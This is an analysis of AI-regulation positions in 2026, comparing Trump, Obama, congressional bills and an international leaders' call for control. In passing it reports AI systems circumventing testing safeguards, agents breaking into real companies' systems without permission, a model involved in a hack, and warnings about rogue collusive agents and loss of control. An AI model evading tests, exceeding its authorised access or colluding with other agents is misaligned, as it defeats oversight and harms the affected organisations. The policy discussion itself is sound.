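On 14 September, the day Obama called for laws on AI, Trump rejected the idea in three posts on Truth Social. He wrote that "the only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs" is a strong and smart president (Edelson, 2026, *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*). The table compares the two men with other politicians on five questions. A dash means the statement or bill used for that row does not answer the question. The rows for Bernie Sanders, Mike Johnson and Josh Hawley use their positions from 2025, before the alarm of September 2026.

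| Politician and date | Danger put first | Slow development? | Binding rules? | Who decides? | China and other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, September 2026 | None ranked first in 2026; weaponisation in 2023 | Welcomes the labs' agreement to slow down | Yes | The public, through elected government | The US should lead on world standards |
| Trump, April to December 2026 | Losing the race to China | No | No new laws, but he has restricted models | The president | Beat China |
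| Hakeem Jeffries, June 2026 | Voters' worries about jobs, data centres and speed | — | Yes | Congress, with both parties | — |
| Adam Schiff, September to December 2026 | Loss of control | Yes, by law | Yes, with approval before release | A federal regulator and independent verifiers | Do not cede ground to China |
| Lori Trahan, June to December 2026 | Cyberattacks | — | Yes, but no federal safety standards | A federal regulator and independent verifiers | — |
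| Bernie Sanders, October to December 2025 | Job losses and concentrated wealth | Halt new data centres | Yes | Elected government, with more power for workers | — |
| Mike Johnson, mid-2025 | Conflicting state laws | — | No state rules for ten years | Washington, not the states | State rules could harm national security |
| Josh Hawley, 2025 | Loss of control and weaponisation | No release before testing | Yes, with daily fines | The Energy Department, then Congress | Cut AI ties with China |
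| Celeste Maloy, December 2026 (from the bill she backs) | Loss of control | Lets officials limit the growth of capabilities | Yes | Government evaluators inside companies | — |
| Signatories of the leaders' call, September 2026 | AI that evades tests and breaks into systems | — | Yes, mandatory testing | Governments, perhaps with a new international body | Common standards and access for all regions |

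Almost everyone in the table wants binding rules of some kind. They disagree much more about whether to slow development and about who should be able to stop a company.

### Trump's words and his actions

Trump opposed restrictions by arguing that winning the AI race with China would help with the risks, and he called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China. His argument is somewhat persuasive on weaponisation, because a country with better AI can better defend itself against a hostile state's AI attacks. It is much weaker on misalignment, because an American model that escapes its developer's control could do as much damage in the United States as a Chinese one, and a faster race leaves less time to detect misalignment.

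Trump has not ruled out safeguards. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he told reporters on 13 September, though the Associated Press noted that he gave no specifics. In April, when Fox Business asked him whether AI needed safeguards or a "kill switch" (a way to turn off a dangerous system), he answered that "there should be". The Future of Life Institute welcomed this as support for an off-switch, which it wants built into AI chips (*FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'*, 2026). His three-word answer is weak evidence of a policy, since the question covered both safeguards and a kill switch. Members of the House went further in July, after an OpenAI model was involved in a hack, by proposing a bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

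Trump's actions went well beyond his statements. On 2 June he signed an executive order that invited developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Fortune wrote that the administration was restricting and selectively releasing frontier systems "with few rules or transparency". The June order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

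The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September, has the same gap between form and practice. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) On 3 December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. No law enforces the promise, but a company will hesitate to break it when the same administration has already forced a competitor to take its best models off the market.

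Trump has therefore used the power that many supporters of regulation want a regulator to have. Obama wants that power to come from rules that Congress writes after a public debate. Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers over these companies", and he prefers to use them case by case. His method is fast, and he can fairly say that voters elected him. But a company can't know beforehand what will get its model withdrawn, the public can't judge an unpublished standard, and the next president could abandon the approach.

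### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the news site Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

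The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It began in June as a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which she wrote with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. According to LawAI, a think tank on AI and the law, Trahan wrote that the announcement of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had led her to support it. In one British government test, Mythos completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take people an estimated 20 hours.

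Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill on 23 July. It defined a catastrophic risk as the risk of a frontier model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act*). That covers an engineered virus or a large cyberattack. It leaves out much of what Obama worries about, such as mass job losses over several years, because they would not be a single incident.

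Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had two main complaints about the July version. The bill would have overridden state laws immediately, although the private auditors meant to check the companies would take years to set up. It also let developers decide whether to release a dangerous model. Trahan's revised bill fixes both problems by keeping stronger state laws and letting the government block a release. But it is still the least demanding of the three, with no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not signed on to it.

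Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of what his press release called a "major AI safety package" (Targeted News Service). The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would turn something like Trump's improvised licensing into law. Schiff's first concern is misalignment. In his newsletter of 13 September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he warned of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and called for a law to ensure that companies pace new developments safely. He also wrote that the country could not cede ground to China, but he did not explain how to do both.

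Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, both Democrats, wrote the SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. It is still a discussion draft, and its sponsors are collecting comments before they introduce it. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against official standards. It would also make developers liable when a model's unintended actions harm third parties.

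The SAFE draft is also the only one of the three that deals directly with recursive improvement. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, make companies keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds and require a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think the oversight requirement would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Evaluators would test models before a company uses them internally, as well as before release. A lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one, so a licence required only for release would come too late to prevent that.

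On safety, the SAFE draft comes closest to what Obama asked for in September. He wanted laws instead of voluntary standards and called a slowdown a good first step, and the draft would give officials a legal way to slow a company down. His more modest 2023 requests, for disclosure and independent checks, are closer to Trahan's bill. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three proposals deals with children or lost jobs. Schiff wrote in September that he was working on separate legislation about work, taxes and energy costs.

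The weakness of the SAFE draft is its timetable. The commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the draft became law in January 2027, those measures would take effect in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

### Where Democrats disagree

Jeffries had settled on a position before Obama gave him advice. On 2 June he called Trump's new executive order "incomplete" and "voluntary", and said it would have no credibility with the public. He wanted a law that was bipartisan, thoughtful and "as comprehensive as possible" (Office of Leader Jeffries, 2026, *Leader Jeffries at CNBC CEO Summit*). He talked about AI mostly in terms of voters' worries about data centres, jobs and speed, much as Obama did in Manhattan. He did not say whether companies should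 slow down, either then or in his reported response to Obama.

Democrats' sharpest public dispute was over state AI laws. The June draft would have stopped states from enforcing some of their own AI rules for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Two Democrats, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, supported the draft. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed it within hours (DLA Piper, 2026). Ted Lieu of California, the vice-chair of the House Democratic caucus, said the draft would not work because it left out too many issues.

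In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Peters praised the July bill for replacing fifty different sets of state rules with uniform standards. His argument was reasonable, since a company that has to satisfy fifty regulators may spend more on lawyers without improving safety. His opponents could reply that New York, California and Illinois already had laws, while Congress had only drafts. A federal law that cancels the state rules before its own checks are working would leave the public less protected for years. The opponents have won for now, because none of the December proposals overrides stronger state laws. Obama takes no side on this in the published excerpts.

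Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who votes with the Democrats, represents the party's populist wing. In October 2025 his committee staff estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. This estimate is weak evidence because the staff had used ChatGPT to judge which jobs AI could do. Sanders proposed a 32-hour working week and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. In December he called for a moratorium on new data centres so that democracy could catch up.

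Obama shares some of Sanders's aims. Both fear that a few rich companies will collect most of the benefits of AI, and Obama himself raised the idea of shorter working weeks in 2023. But Sanders sees technology billionaires as the opponents, whereas Obama offers AI executives his advice and promotes Project Blueprint, which brings them together with Democratic lawmakers. A data centre moratorium is an imprecise way to reduce risk, since it limits computing power and not what companies do with it.

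"Populist" and "industry-friendly" describe the ends of the party better than the people in between. Schiff sounded friendly to industry when he welcomed the biggest AI companies' requests for regulation, but in the same newsletter he warned that rules must not lock in monopolies or bypass important state laws. Three months later he proposed making companies ask permission before they release a model.

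### Republicans in Congress

As speaker, Johnson has had great influence over which bills the House votes on. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Jeffries claimed in June that House Republicans had been "ordered to kill" a bipartisan process because Trump wanted to dominate the issue. Jeffries, who is Johnson's chief opponent, gave no evidence for the order, but the lack of votes shows at least that AI was not a priority.

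Johnson's clearest position is that states should not regulate AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Johnson defended it, arguing that fifty different sets of rules could harm national security. The Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1. Johnson and Obama both want the federal government to set the rules, but the ban would have blocked state laws without putting any federal rules in their place.

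Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, is closer to Obama on binding rules than Johnson is, and in some ways stricter than Obama. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to have the Energy Department test their most advanced models. A company that released a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Hawley also wants to ban AI companions for children. He is harsher than Obama on China, and in January 2025 he proposed cutting off AI trade and research between China and the United States.

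Maloy's support makes the SAFE draft the only bipartisan proposal of the three, but one Republican is far from enough to pass it. Even after the Democrats' victory in the November midterms, Trump could veto a bill. But other Republicans are looking for a position between Trump's and Schiff's. Obernolte was still talking to Trahan in December. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, argued in Transformer that his party should respond to voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast.

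### The leaders' call for control

Outside the United States, 22 leaders and ministers signed a joint statement in September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the version published on 21 September, lists Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, first. Other signatories include Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mark Carney of Canada, Anthony Albanese of Australia, William Ruto of Kenya and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. News reports counted 21 countries, but this list covers 20, because both Finland's president and its prime minister signed. Six signatories are heads of state, eleven are prime ministers and three are foreign ministers.

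The signatories cite recent cases of AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and gaining access to real systems without permission. They make three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise.
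3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

On the third point, the leaders are more specific than Obama, who has not said what form international rules should take. They are less specific than he is about speed. In the text, they mention warnings that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks, but they do not ask companies to slow down. The word "mandatory" is also weaker than it looks, because it appears in a request to companies and they do not say who would punish a company that refused.

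The call's main weakness is that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed it by 22 September, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Most frontier labs are American or Chinese, so the signatories can regulate what those labs sell in their countries but not how the labs train models at home. That is a good argument for Obama's view that Washington should lead, though other governments have started without waiting for it. In *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) report that Støre said he kept hearing from Trump that only beating China mattered. When Støre texted Carney about the plan, Carney replied "Of course. We're in" within ten minutes.

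Two of the absentees have since announced their own initiatives. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron's office published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which cites the leaders' statement and promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Obama had made much the same complaint about voluntary standards in the United States. Three days later, Britain and Norway agreed to work together on AI security and international governance in the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026).

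### What House Democrats have done since the midterms

The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so House Democrats have spent the weeks since the election preparing. Trahan revised her bill, and Beyer and Jacobs released the SAFE draft with Maloy. Lieu promised in June that the Democrats' AI commission would propose its own framework by the end of the year, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*. Bills that have not passed by the end of the old Congress will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

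Democrats and Republicans also questioned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, in early December about the diversion of its chips to China. Those hearings concerned smuggling and security more than AI safety, but they suggest how Democrats might use their majority.

Trahan argued in Transformer's series on the 2028 election that her party can't wait until then to deliver safeguards. Obama asked for a framework once Democrats hold the House and for a plan from the 2028 candidates, and her bill fits the first request better.

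### Did Obama influence any of this?

Several of these politicians agree with Obama, but the public record of autumn 2026 contains little good evidence that he influenced them, such as a sponsor crediting him or a proposal changing after he spoke in a way that nothing else explains.

Much of the legislative work began before Obama spoke. Jeffries had promised in June to revive the bipartisan process in the next Congress, and Trahan had introduced her bill in July. On the morning of the Manhattan fundraiser, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. The day before Obama's thread on X, Schiff rejected "unenforceable voluntary commitments" and noted that he had done so before.

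Others named different causes. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presented the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to the lab employees' July statement. The act would have CAISI track how far AI systems are developing their successors. Støre was also reacting to the labs. He told a Norwegian news agency that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, 2026, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*).

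Trahan strengthened the FRONTIER Act after September, but fellow Democrats and Americans for Responsible Innovation had been asking for such changes since the summer, so the timing is weak evidence of Obama's influence. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for governing AI in early October (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*). The timing is equally weak evidence in her case, because her position gave her reason enough to do so.

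A better explanation for the agreement is that Obama and politicians of both parties were responding to many of the same events. The politicians had seen what Mythos could do, read about agents that broke into real companies, and heard the labs' own staff warn of disaster. By mid-July, Axios reported, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all called for regulation.

Obama may still have had undocumented influence. He talks privately with Amodei and Altman, and his remarks put AI on front pages during an election campaign. His influence on Biden's 2023 order is better documented, because Biden's chief of staff confirmed it on the record. Jeffries could be a similar case if he becomes speaker in January and opens the "very public conversation" Obama suggested. Even then, it would be hard to tell how much credit Obama deserved, since Jeffries was already planning a law three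 months before Obama advised him.
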